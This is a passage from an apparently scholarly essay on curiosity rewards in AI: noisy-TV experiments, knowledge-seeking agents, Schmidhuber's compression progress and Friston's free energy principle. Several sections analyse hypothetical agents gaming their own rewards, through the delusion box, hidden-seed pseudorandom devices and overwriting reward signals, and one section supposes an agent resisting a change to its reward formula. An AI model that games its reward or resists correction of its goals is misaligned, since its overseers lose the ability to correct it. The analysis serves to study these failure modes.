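| Learning progress monitoring | Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
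| Ensemble | Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | Error in copying a fixed network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Prediction error on what the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row shows the remedy that fails when the agent has a remote control, and its coverage collapsed here too. The ensemble relies instead on disagreement among several models, which disappears once they have all trained on the same static and make the same bland prediction. Without noise, the ensemble explored more than learning progress monitoring. With noise it explored less, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and there were only five runs.

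In the Atari tests, a random photograph again appeared when the agent idled. Learning progress monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. With the photographs, its score fell by 3.9 percent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 percent in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 percent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method that had been best at *Space Invaders* without the photographs scored zero with them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, learning progress monitoring began to score well within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. The intrinsic reward from learning progress monitoring faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent reached a new area.

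Rewarding improvement leaves a different loophole. A network that learns one thing may get worse at another, and a reward that looks only at the latest observation ignores the loss. An agent could in principle go back and forth between two rooms, forgetting each while it studied the other, and collect a reward for progress every time. Bhaskara and Wang try to avoid this by counting the change in error over everything the agent has visited. Recomputing all those errors at every step would be too expensive, but most of the terms cancel when they add up the changes over a whole training run and weight late rewards as heavily as early ones. Each visit is left with a simple reward:

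error at the time of the visit − error that will remain when training is over.

The agent can't know the second quantity in advance, so another network estimates it. If error is measured as surprisal, coin B is worth 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits on average and coin A is worth nothing, which is exactly the information gain. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, this method produced a more accurate world model in less time than rewards for prediction error, novelty or copying a fixed network.

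The error that remains after training depends on the learner as well as on the world. An encrypted film looks like static to anyone who can't decrypt it, and an agent with this reward would learn to ignore it. A more capable agent might find the key and then have good reason to watch. So two agents with the same reward formula can differ in what they treat as noise.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

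These practical rewards are approximations, and their quirks might come from the networks rather than the goals. Theorists have also studied the goals without these approximations. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an ideal agent with no teacher or outside reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer, it considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and initially gives more weight to simpler ones.

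Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that comes with working demonstrations, compares two versions. Let w(ν) be the weight that an agent gives to hypothesis ν, and let ν(e) be the probability of observation e if ν is true. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

The entropy-seeking agent gets utility −log ξ(e), so it wants observations that it considers improbable. The information-seeking agent gets utility equal to the fall in the entropy of its weights,

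H(w before e) − H(w after e).

An agent with this second utility, which rewards certainty, would make the same plans as an agent that wanted information. Each has to choose before it knows what it will see, and averaged over everything it expects to see, the fall in entropy equals the information gain. The two can still differ for a single observation, as they did for the forecaster with the barometer, so the two agents might react differently to the same reading.

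Orseau's original agent was entropy-seeking. It works in deterministic environments, where anything unexpected is also something to learn, but fails when events are random. Aslanides explains that if a device picks symbols at random from a large enough set, the surprise it provides will outweigh whatever the agent could learn elsewhere. A device with 1,024 equally likely symbols supplies 10 bits of surprise at every step indefinitely. In a simulated grid of 100 squares with one noisy square, the entropy-seeking agents fixated on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

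*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) develops the information-seeking agent for worlds that contain chance. It shows that the agent does not treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. This is a much stronger result than any of the maze experiments, but it applies to an agent that nobody can build. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a program could approach nearly optimal behaviour if it ran for long enough, though it could never determine how close it was.

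Leike and Hutter also give an example in which the entropy-seeking agent goes wrong without a noisy television. The agent can take action α, which reveals which of two environments it is in, or action β, which reveals nothing. Either action may end the world before the agent sees anything. It sees something with probability 0.1 after α and 0.5 after β. If the formula leaves out the cases in which the world ends, but does not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, α scores 0.43 and β scores 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. With rescaling, α scores 1 and β scores 0, so it chooses α.

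Even the information-seeking agent may never finish learning. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before Tuesday can refute. There are endless hypotheses like it, and the agent's initial weights determine how probable it considers them.

### The delusion box

An agent that controls its own senses can supply itself with distracting observations, without a television. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau describe a hypothetical device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. The agent can give the box any program to change each observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau then ask which ideal agents would use the box.

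A reward-seeking agent would program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would show itself the observations that count as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for each correct guess, would feed itself a simple sequence and stop observing the world.

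The knowledge-seeking agent has less use for the box. It aims to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Because it wrote the box's program, it already knows what the program will do, and the output can rule out little beyond worlds that have no such box. To find out which of the remaining worlds it lives in, it has to let real observations through. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He adds that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

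Ring and Orseau call their results statements with arguments rather than theorems with proofs. Their arguments directly cover only an agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box consistently. It might try the box to learn what the box does, and then lose interest.

A more serious problem is that noise can still distract their knowledge-seeking agent, because it chooses actions to maximize the entropy of its observations. Orseau concedes in the MIRI interview that the agent might stare at a badly tuned television forever, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion. If its world contained any real randomness, it could program the delusion box to block out everything else. The information-seeking agent has no reason to do that, because it expects to learn nothing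 from the noise. The delusion box argument thus explains why a curious agent can't satisfy itself with observations it has made up, and the 2013 theory explains why random ones won't satisfy it either.

Both concern ideal agents whose utility depends on what they have really learned. The agents in the mazes instead receive a number that a program computes from prediction errors. An agent that could overwrite that number would be in the same position as the reward-seeking agent, and the argument gives no reason why it wouldn't set the number as high as possible.

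Ring and Orseau also ask what happens when the environment can alter an agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then acts like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if its code changes. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, since it must remain intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone does not meet its goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI because it behaves as its designers intended. This does not settle how it would treat people.

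### Where each kind of curiosity leads

Any forecast that advanced minds will become curious depends heavily on the formula used to define curiosity. A paperclip maker that came to value surprise would do best to build a good random number generator and watch it. It would not need telescopes, laboratories or other minds. If it valued information gain instead, it would ignore the generator and run experiments, but it could run out of questions. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses left, it could expect to gain at most about 10 bits by finding out which was true, and a random device with 1,024 equally likely symbols supplies that much surprise in a single step. If it valued learning progress, it would look for things it could master quickly, which would depend on how it learned.

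Researchers made each of the changes that moved these rewards from novelty toward knowledge, so the history does not show curiosity maturing on its own. They saw agents stuck in front of televisions, decided that this was not what they had meant by curiosity, and wrote a new formula. They judged the agents by rooms found, points scored and the accuracy of their world models, which a surprise-seeking agent values only as sources of surprise. Such an agent could understand that it would learn nothing from the static and still keep watching. By Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their present goals, it would also have a reason to resist the new formula, since an agent that valued information gain would turn the television off.

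## Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes a rule for how an agent can choose what to look at. The agent keeps a record of everything it has sensed and done, looks for shorter ways to write it, and earns a reward for every bit it saves. Schmidhuber argues that the same drive is behind human art, science and humour. He has also forecast that AIs will be fascinated by humans.

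### The formula

Let h be the agent's whole history so far, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to record it, including the length of p itself. If learning turns the compressor p_old into p_new, the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Both terms use the same history. Otherwise the agent would lose reward merely by seeing more, since a longer record usually takes more bits.

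The agent gets no reward for watching static, because no amount of learning shortens its record of what it saw. In a dark room it soon finds the rule "always black", and after that it can't shorten the record any further. Schmidhuber calls both cases boring. The agent gets a reward only while it is discovering a new regularity. He gives Newton's law of gravity as an example, since a few symbols shorten the record of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity shortened the record again by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions.

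Compression progress is similar to learning progress but stricter. It covers the whole history, so an agent can't gain by forgetting one room while studying another. Because C includes the length of the compressor, an agent also gains nothing by copying its observations into its model. However, Schmidhuber (2010) reports in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the working systems built by then had used only parts of their histories to save computation.

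The 2010 paper also describes a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds noise. To keep earning rewards, the agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

### Beauty, jokes and science

Schmidhuber defines the beauty of a thing, for a particular observer at a particular time, as the negative of the number of bits the observer needs to describe it. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen takes few bits, because the observer has to record only the differences. How interesting the thing is depends on how fast its beauty is rising:

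interestingness = rate of change of beauty.

So a beautiful thing can become dull once the observer has fully learned it. A listener choosing a song should avoid one they have just heard ten times, and also one so strange that it sounds like noise. Schmidhuber says that people who have studied the rules of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more, presumably because they can hear patterns that others miss.

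According to this theory, a joke joins familiar ideas so that the whole is shorter to describe than the separate parts were. Artists do something similar with images and sounds, often without being able to say what the new regularity is. Scientists also look for regularities but state them formally. Schmidhuber says that when he learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed "an idiotic grin" in the mirror whenever he improved.

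The theory explains quite well why novelty wears off and why taste depends on knowledge. It explains less well how a joke differs from a proof, since a proof can also make many facts follow from a few. Schmidhuber acknowledges that much of his evidence is anecdotal and suggests an experiment in which people try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and report how much they enjoy it. If he is right, their enjoyment should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish when the predictions are perfect.

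### The hidden seed

Schmidhuber presented these ideas at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, and Yudkowsky objected from the audience. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe the objection in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an AI that wanted only simple explanations for its observations could build devices that turn a short "seed" into complicated data, and then reveal the seed. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the same kind of counterexample to Steve Rayhawk, who described it to him in 2009.

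The devices would use a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a seed into a long sequence that looks like coin flips to anyone without the seed. Suppose a device emits 1,000,000 bits from a 128-bit seed and then displays the seed. At first the agent can find no pattern, so it needs 1,000,128 bits to record the output and the seed. Once it learns to recompute the output, it needs to record only the seed and the generator's program. The program might take 5,000 bits, so the agent earns about 995,000 bits of reward. The next device can use the same generator, and the agent then earns almost the full million because it already has the program.

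Adding up the rewards over a lifetime shows why this works so well. Each observation adds to the record the bits it cost when it arrived, and each improvement removes some. For an agent that starts with an empty record and a compressor of negligible length,

total reward = bits the observations cost on arrival − bits the whole record takes at the end.

The device supplies observations that look completely random at first and later turn out to be very simple. These are the best observations for the agent, because it receives no penalty for taking in data that it cannot compress.

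The podcast *CoRecursive* describes a contest to compress 1,000 megabytes of Wikipedia text. The common program gzip reduces the text to 322.8 megabytes, and the prize target is 110.8. The table applies the same ratios to a million bits of text, for an agent that starts out compressing as well as gzip and learns enough to reach the target.

| A million bits of data | Bits on arrival | Bits after learning | Reward |
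|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness, rule already known | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Encyclopedia text | 322,800 | 110,800 | 212,000 |
| Device, generator already known | 1,000,128 | About 128 | About 1,000,000 |

An agent that began with no knowledge of text would save about 889,000 bits, not far short of the million it would save on the device. It could do this only once, because it would already compress the next million bits of similar text to about 110,800 bits when they arrived. Compressing that text further could save at most that much, while the agent would save another million on the next device.

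Schmidhuber estimates that a lifetime of human sensory input could be stored at about 100,000 bits per second, which comes to 240 million bits for a 40-minute symphony. If studying the symphony let a listener save a tenth of that, the reward would be 24 million bits. Watching the devices' output at the same rate for the same time would give a reward of nearly 240 million bits. A symphony could match that only if it sounded like static at first and then turned out to follow entirely from a few hundred bits.

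A theorem may earn almost nothing, because it already follows from the axioms. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n². A program that adds them one by one is about as short as a program that squares n, so the theorem saves hardly any bits. Schmidhuber also considers a measure that counts running time,

C = length of p + log₂(running time of p),

in which halving the time is worth one bit. Replacing 10,000 additions with one multiplication then earns about 13 bits. A theorem that made an impossibly slow prediction feasible could earn far more. So could a law of nature, since it can shorten the record of everything the agent has already seen. But it can't save more bits than that record takes up, and the agent can discover it only once.

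Schmidhuber's examples show that making art and doing science produce compression progress, and that an agent seeking it would do better with them than with watching static. But predicting what a capable agent that wants nothing else would do requires knowing whether art and science produce the most progress available, which the examples don't show. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an experiment from the 1970s in which biologists bred beetles for low population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, but none held back from eating. Restraint would also have lowered population growth, but the beetles evolved other ways of doing so.

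### Whether an agent can surprise itself

The trick fails if the agent knows the seed in advance. The agent could then predict every bit of the output, so it would need almost no bits to encode the output when it arrived and could not compress it further.

But the agent can build the device without knowing the seed. The device could draw its seed from physical noise, such as the hiss of an electronic component, and keep it in sealed memory until the output is finished. The agent would know exactly how the device worked and still be unable to predict its output. It could in effect manufacture a red box, without help from another mind and without holding any false beliefs.

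Forgetting is a less reliable method. If the agent forgets the seed after compressing the output, the record grows by about a million bits, and by Schmidhuber's formula the agent loses as much reward as it would regain by relearning the seed. The agent could instead choose a seed and erase every trace of it before the device starts, which would work but would break the first rule of his 2008 framework, to store everything.

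After a few devices, the agent will also have learned to look for a seed and apply it. Whether further devices still earn it rewards depends on how C treats later data. One measure in Schmidhuber's 2010 paper tests a model on how well it predicts each event from earlier ones. The seed appears only after the output, so the old model could not have used it. The new model has stored the seed and can predict every bit, so each device earns a fresh reward. A different measure could let the old compressor look ahead to the seed. The rewards would then soon end, because the compressor would no longer be improving. But under that measure, an agent that could already read would earn nothing from a textbook that explained its earlier observations.

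### Time limits

The hidden-seed case also depends on how much computation the agent can use. Looks points out that if running time doesn't matter, the agent does not need to be given the seed. It can store the start of the output and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that start, then generates the rest. This description takes only a few hundred bits plus the generator's program, so revealing the seed barely shortens it.

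The gain is also small if we count running time by its logarithm, as in the formula above. Trying 2¹²⁸ seeds, at perhaps 2⁷ steps each, takes about 2¹³⁵ steps. Generating a million bits from a known seed takes about 2²⁰ steps. The seed therefore saves about 135 − 20 = 115 bits. In Looks's example, an n-bit seed produces 2ⁿ bits of output, and the gain is only about log n, or 7 bits for a 128-bit seed.

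No real agent could carry out this search. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. The cryptographer David Wagner (2001) similarly argued on a mailing list that a perfect compressor would have to be able to break every cipher.

Schmidhuber's practical agents have a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, so they can't search for seeds in this way. Such limits matter in his theory because an observer that could compress everything perfectly at once would have little left to discover. The counterexample therefore holds for the agents the theory was meant for, as Looks also concludes. A more capable agent might break a weak generator and find its output boring, but it could switch to a stronger generator or a longer seed.

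### Replies and repairs

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, restate the theory but do not answer the hidden-seed case. They ask how an agent could tell which data will yield progress before spending effort on them. Under two of the three sets of assumptions they analyse, the chance of another breakthrough falls roughly as 2⁻ˢ, where s is how far the search has gone, in bits of model complexity, since the last breakthrough. They also ran about 2.5 billion short programs in three simple computing systems and found the same general trend.

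This rule might lead an agent to abandon a device's output before the seed appeared, because the output shows no progress until then. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow an agent to adjust its expectations when it knows what kind of data it has. An agent that built the device would know that a large saving was coming.

Schmidhuber's earlier work contains two possible defences. In the 2010 paper he says that an agent will be discouraged from creating more patterns of a kind that its compressor finds too hard to detect. This covers a seed that stays hidden, but revealing the seed makes the pattern easy to use. He also treats curiosity as an addition to outside rewards, useful mainly when those are rare, and admits that it can make an agent do worse in some environments. That is a reasonable defence of curiosity as an aid to learning, but not of compression progress as a good final goal. If an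 agent simply adds the two rewards together, a million bits from each device could easily outweigh the reward for its real task.

Compression progress is easier to defend as a theory of human psychology. Looks observes that most people would find the hidden seed very uninteresting, but a defender could answer that nobody can run the generator in their head, so learning the seed doesn't shorten anything in their memory. A fairer test would use a pattern people can check, such as the digits of π, which Schmidhuber uses as an example of data that look random but have a short program. Someone who learns that a puzzling string of digits comes from π may enjoy the discovery, but few people would want to spend their lives on such strings, even if each one were new.

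Looks suggests weighting kinds of data differently, so that progress on books or human faces would count but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. He admits that this is less elegant, but thinks it is closer to how people work, since they care about faces and relationships before they try to compress anything.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, change what the agent has to compress. They score every improvement on a fixed set of test data that the agent cannot choose or alter. If E is the model's average error on those data, the rewards add up to

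E at the start − E at the end.

The total can't exceed the real improvement, and a device outside the test set adds nothing to the total unless it also helps with the test data. In their experiments, progress measured on data that the agent chose was about 40 times the progress on the fixed set. They also show that the reward must count losses as well as gains, or the agent can again earn reward by forgetting and relearning.

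This protection can fail if the test set is small and the agent can train on it, because a powerful model can memorize the answers. In one such test, the model appeared to improve by 2.39 units while its error on fresh data rose by 1.50. The practical benefit was also modest. On a mixture of learnable puzzles and pure noise, an agent given the fixed-test reward spent 21.9 percent of its training on noise, compared with 25 percent expected from choosing at random and 50.4 percent with a reward based on prediction error.

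Both repairs block the hidden seed by having someone decide in advance which data matter. A designer who chose human books, music and science would get an agent interested in those things while it still had something to learn from them. But that interest would come from the designer's choice, and an agent that came to value compression progress on its own would have no reason to adopt either repair. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that general intelligences, human and artificial, may eventually share a sense of what is interesting, but they note that what helps a human learn may not help a machine that knows different things and learns differently.

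## Free energy and the minimization of surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed, in his free energy principle, that anything that persists behaves as if it were avoiding surprise. Agents that value information gain or compression progress, by contrast, seek surprises they can learn to explain. If Friston is right, any advanced mind that persisted would behave as if it were avoiding surprise, whatever it wanted at first, so low surprise is a natural candidate for a universal value.

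### A computable bound on surprisal

An agent that observes o has a surprisal of −ln p(o). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. To work out p(o), the agent must add up the probabilities of every hidden state x of the world that could have produced the observation:

p(o) = Σ p(o, x).

A realistic world has far too many hidden states for that. Variational free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute using its beliefs, q(x), which give a probability to each hidden state. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derive it in a few steps. They first multiply and divide each term by q(x), which changes nothing:

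−ln p(o) = −ln Σ q(x) [p(o, x) / q(x)].

The sum is now an average, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality), so

−ln p(o) ≤ −Σ q(x) ln [p(o, x) / q(x)] = F.

F is the variational free energy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives two ways to rewrite it:

F = D(q(x) ‖ p(x | o)) − ln p(o)

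F = D(q(x) ‖ p(x)) − Σ q(x) ln p(o | x).

Free energy, F, can be written as the surprisal plus the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the correct ones, so better beliefs bring F closer to the surprisal. It can also be written as the sum of how far the beliefs have moved from their starting point and how badly they explain the observation. The agent can compute this second sum without knowing the correct beliefs.

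Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cat is in the kitchen. A cat would make a noise with probability 0.8, and an empty kitchen would make one with probability 0.2. The overall probability of a noise is therefore 0.26, so hearing one has a surprisal of 1.35 nats. If the listener hears a noise and still believes there is a 10 percent chance of a cat, the free energy F is 1.47 nats. Raising that belief to 31 percent, the value given by Bayes' rule, lowers F to its minimum of 1.35 nats.

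Action can reduce surprisal. If the listener puts in earplugs, they will observe silence, which has a probability of 0.74 under their model. The surprisal then falls to 0.30, although the earplugs have no effect on the cat. Active inference is a theory and design method in which perception and action both minimize free energy, perception by changing beliefs and action by changing observations.

### Why anything that persists would minimize it

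An organism can survive in only a narrow range of conditions. A fish spends nearly all its time in water, so being in water is a probable state for it and being on dry land is an improbable one. The average surprisal of its states is their entropy, and if that grew without limit, the fish would soon die. Anything that lasts must therefore keep its average surprisal low, which it can do by keeping an upper bound on surprisal low.

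In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this idea as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, summarizes it as "avoid surprises and you will last longer". He admits that part of it is a tautology, since "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently", and compares it to the tautology that the fittest survive. But he thinks the mathematics of free energy also explains how organisms avoid surprise. They can't compute surprisal directly, so they must somehow infer what causes their sensations.

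Later versions of the principle divide the world into external, sensory, active and internal states. For a cell, the membrane might supply the sensory and active states. Sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if, once they are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. Under further conditions, the internal states are supposed to change as if they encoded beliefs about the external states and were lowering free energy.

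If this is right, it would describe any machine that lasts. It would be a universal description, like the theorem by Richens and colleagues that capable agents contain world models.

### Objections to the mathematics

The description may not be universal. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that the principle's defenders had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. The causal definition requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The statistical definition requires that they be independent given the blanket's state. The paper constructs some four-variable systems that satisfy only the causal definition and others that satisfy only the statistical one.

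They also gave counterexamples to the "free energy lemma", the step in the original argument that rewrites a system's motion as a descent on free energy. Even where the lemma holds, the beliefs that the internal states supposedly encode can be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. The counterexamples don't apply to newer versions of the argument, which assign the beliefs to the most likely internal state for a given state of the blanket. But anyone could calculate that state from the blanket alone, so it is unclear in what sense the inside of the system holds the beliefs.

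In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the required conditions on the simplest systems they could find, with linear dynamics, random noise and weak connections between the parts. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases. They mostly required an organism and its surroundings to influence each other symmetrically, which is rare in living things.

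Aguilera and colleagues' second objection is that the principle links free energy to a system's average motion over many histories, and a single history can look different. In one simulation, the path that followed the free energy gradient wandered at random while the real system did not. With weak connections, the two agreed only if there was no noise and the agent watched its environment without affecting it. They compare this to saying that organisms maximize their fitness on average, which doesn't help much in predicting what any one organism will do next.

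Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results as accurate but deny that the results undermine the principle. They say the critique misinterprets how surprisal relates to free energy, especially at their minimum values. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a different worry in 2022. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of someone's model, and they argued that treating one as a real boundary in nature requires further justification.

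The word "inference" may also suggest too much. *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, which criticizes a related theory of the brain, points out that "inferring the causes" of an input can mean only fitting the parameters of a statistical model. A system can do this without being able to anticipate the results of its actions.

All these objections concern the claim that free-energy minimizers arise on their own. Biehl and colleagues note that their critique does not apply to theories that assume an agent that minimizes free energy. Engineers can build such agents, whose behaviour depends on a second formula.

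### Expected free energy

To plan, an agent needs a version of free energy for observations it has not made yet. Active inference represents the agent's goals as a probability distribution over observations, p̃(o), which gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers. The expected free energy of a plan is

G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(x | o) ‖ q(x))],

where E is an average over the outcomes the agent expects from the plan. The first part is low when the plan will probably lead to preferred outcomes. The second is the expected information gain, with a minus sign, so a plan that teaches the agent more has a lower G. The agent favours plans with low G.

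Suppose an agent can sit in a dark room or go to a kitchen that has food 80 percent of the time. Its preferences give darkness a probability of 0.01, food 0.89 and no food 0.10. Leaving out information gain for now, the dark room costs −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats. The kitchen costs

−0.8 ln 0.89 − 0.2 ln 0.10 = 0.55.

The agent goes to the kitchen. A second agent gives darkness a probability of 0.98 and each of the other outcomes 0.01, and it stays in the dark.

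| | Dark room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that prefers food | 4.61 | 0.55 |
| Agent that prefers darkness | 0.02 | 4.61 |

Including curiosity doesn't change either agent's choice. If going to the kitchen reveals whether there is food, the agent gains 0.50 nats of information on average. That lowers the expected free energy of going there to 0.05 for the first agent and 4.10 for the second. The agents use the same formula and have the same accurate beliefs about the kitchen, and differ only in p̃.

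### The dark-room problem

Critics have long asked why organisms that minimize surprise don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In the 2012 debate, Friston answers that the objection confuses two quantities. The entropy of an agent's sensations, H(s), is low in a dark room for any agent. The average surprisal of those sensations under the agent's own model m, H(s | m), is low only for an agent that expects darkness, as cave animals do. An agent that expects a stimulating environment finds the room surprising and leaves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the problem a mere misapprehension about the word "surprise".

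Thornton, the information theorist, replies that the theory can then accommodate almost any behaviour. He imagines robots that film football matches. They all minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing because it expects images to consist of blobs. Another expects texture and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third, which understands football, recognizes the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees.

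*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raised the objection again, against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimize errors in its predictions. It argues that hunger wouldn't drive such a mind out of the room, because a person lying in the dark can predict very well that they will get hungrier and then die. The reply that people leave because they predict they won't linger in dark rooms is either false, since people may not make such predictions, or trivially true, since one could explain any behaviour that way. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly objected that the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained nothing by saying that people talk to themselves because they reinforce their own behaviour.

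Two groups published replies. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say that organisms make optimistic predictions, and that there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction. For example, an organism continues to predict adequate blood sugar during a famine, and the mismatch leads it to look for food. How confident the organism is in a prediction determines whether it acts to fulfil the prediction or revises it. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one.

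Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that leaving the room may increase prediction errors at first but reduce them in the long run, because the agent learns about its world. They also describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis itself.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone answer that people would still want to leave a room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else a body needs. Their more serious objection is that "optimistic" means predicting what one wants, so the theory still relies on the desires it was supposed to replace. They also consider pessimists, such as someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and asks friends to stop them. An agent that acts to make its predictions come true would drink more instead. A dying patient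 who takes a long-planned trip is also unlikely to be doing it to improve their future predictions.

Expected free energy can account for the drinker because it uses one distribution for what the agent expects and another, p̃, for what it prefers. But p̃ is then effectively a desire. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, describes the theory's toolkit as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", and an agent without p̃ would fit that description. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* confirms that without preferences, an agent that minimizes free energy is only trying to get its beliefs right.

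Friston's answer shows that his theory doesn't drive every agent into a dark room. But according to that answer, where an agent goes depends on its model, so the theory predicts little about an agent whose model nobody has specified.

### A paperclip maximizer as a free-energy minimizer

The same method can turn almost any goal into a set of predictions. Consider again the machine that can gamble on an even chance of 300 paperclips or none, or make 100 for certain. Let its preferences over the number of paperclips n be

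p̃(n) = e^(n/100) / Z,

where Z makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The first part of expected free energy is then

−E[ln p̃(n)] = ln Z − E[n]/100.

Since ln Z is the same for every plan, minimizing this quantity is the same as maximizing the expected number of paperclips. The quantity is 1.67 nats for the gamble and 2.17 for the certain 100, so the machine gambles, just as an expected-utility maximizer would. Changing the sign of the exponent gives a machine that minimizes the expected number of paperclips. The quantity is then 1.85 for the gamble and 1.35 for the certain 100, so this machine takes the certain 100.

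The information-gain part could change a close decision, but a designer can make its influence as small as they like by replacing 100 with a smaller number, which makes the preferences stronger. The method works whenever the probabilities can add up to 1, which is always possible with a finite list of outcomes. A paperclip maximizer can therefore minimize free energy without changing its goal.

Friston might object that some models are better than others. In the 2012 debate he says that each environment has a single optimal inhabitant, the one whose model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution selects it. If so, the principle would favour some goals over others after all. Clark, the philosopher, replies that a wood contains many species, all of which avoid fatal surprises for a time, and he doubts that the principle could identify the best one. Friston thinks he could rank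 them by the entropy of their sensations over time. But a ranking of woodland animals does not show which goals would win among machines, because builders can choose their machines' preferences and supply their power.

A mind that could edit itself could also avoid surprise by changing its preferences to match whatever happens. The agent that prefers food could rewrite itself to prefer darkness, and would then find the dark room nearly free of surprise. But under its present preferences, a future in the dark has a surprise of 4.61 nats, so Bostrom's argument about protecting present goals applies to this agent too.

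### Whether curiosity follows from the principle

Supporters of active inference count it as an advantage that expected free energy includes information gain, because researchers in reinforcement learning usually add curiosity by hand. Millidge and colleagues asked whether it really comes from the principle. They argue that the natural way to extend free energy into the future is to keep the original formula and average it over the observations the agent expects. They call the result the free energy of the future:

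FEF = E[ln q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)].

Expected free energy is

G = E[ln q(x) − ln p̃(o, x)].

The first formula uses the agent's beliefs after the observation and the second uses its beliefs before it. The difference between them is exactly the information gain:

G = FEF − expected information gain.

Like the original free energy, FEF is an upper bound on surprisal, in this case the average surprisal of future observations under the agent's preferences. G is usually lower than that surprisal, and seeking information lowers it further. When Millidge and colleagues split FEF into parts in the same way as F, information gain appears as a term that raises FEF, and they conclude that the agent would explore as little as possible. In the kitchen example this term cancels out, because the agent draws perfect inferences and has preferences only about what it observes. FEF is then 0.55 whether or not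 the visit teaches the agent anything, so the agent is indifferent to learning. Minimizing FEF doesn't make the agent curious in either case. Millidge and colleagues write that the information-seeking part of G is "present by construction".

All three of them also signed the reply to Sun and Firestone, which says that such terms arise naturally from the mathematics. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless there is some independent reason to choose a formula that contains the term. Millidge and colleagues offer one candidate, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants:

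D(q(o, x) ‖ p̃(o, x)).

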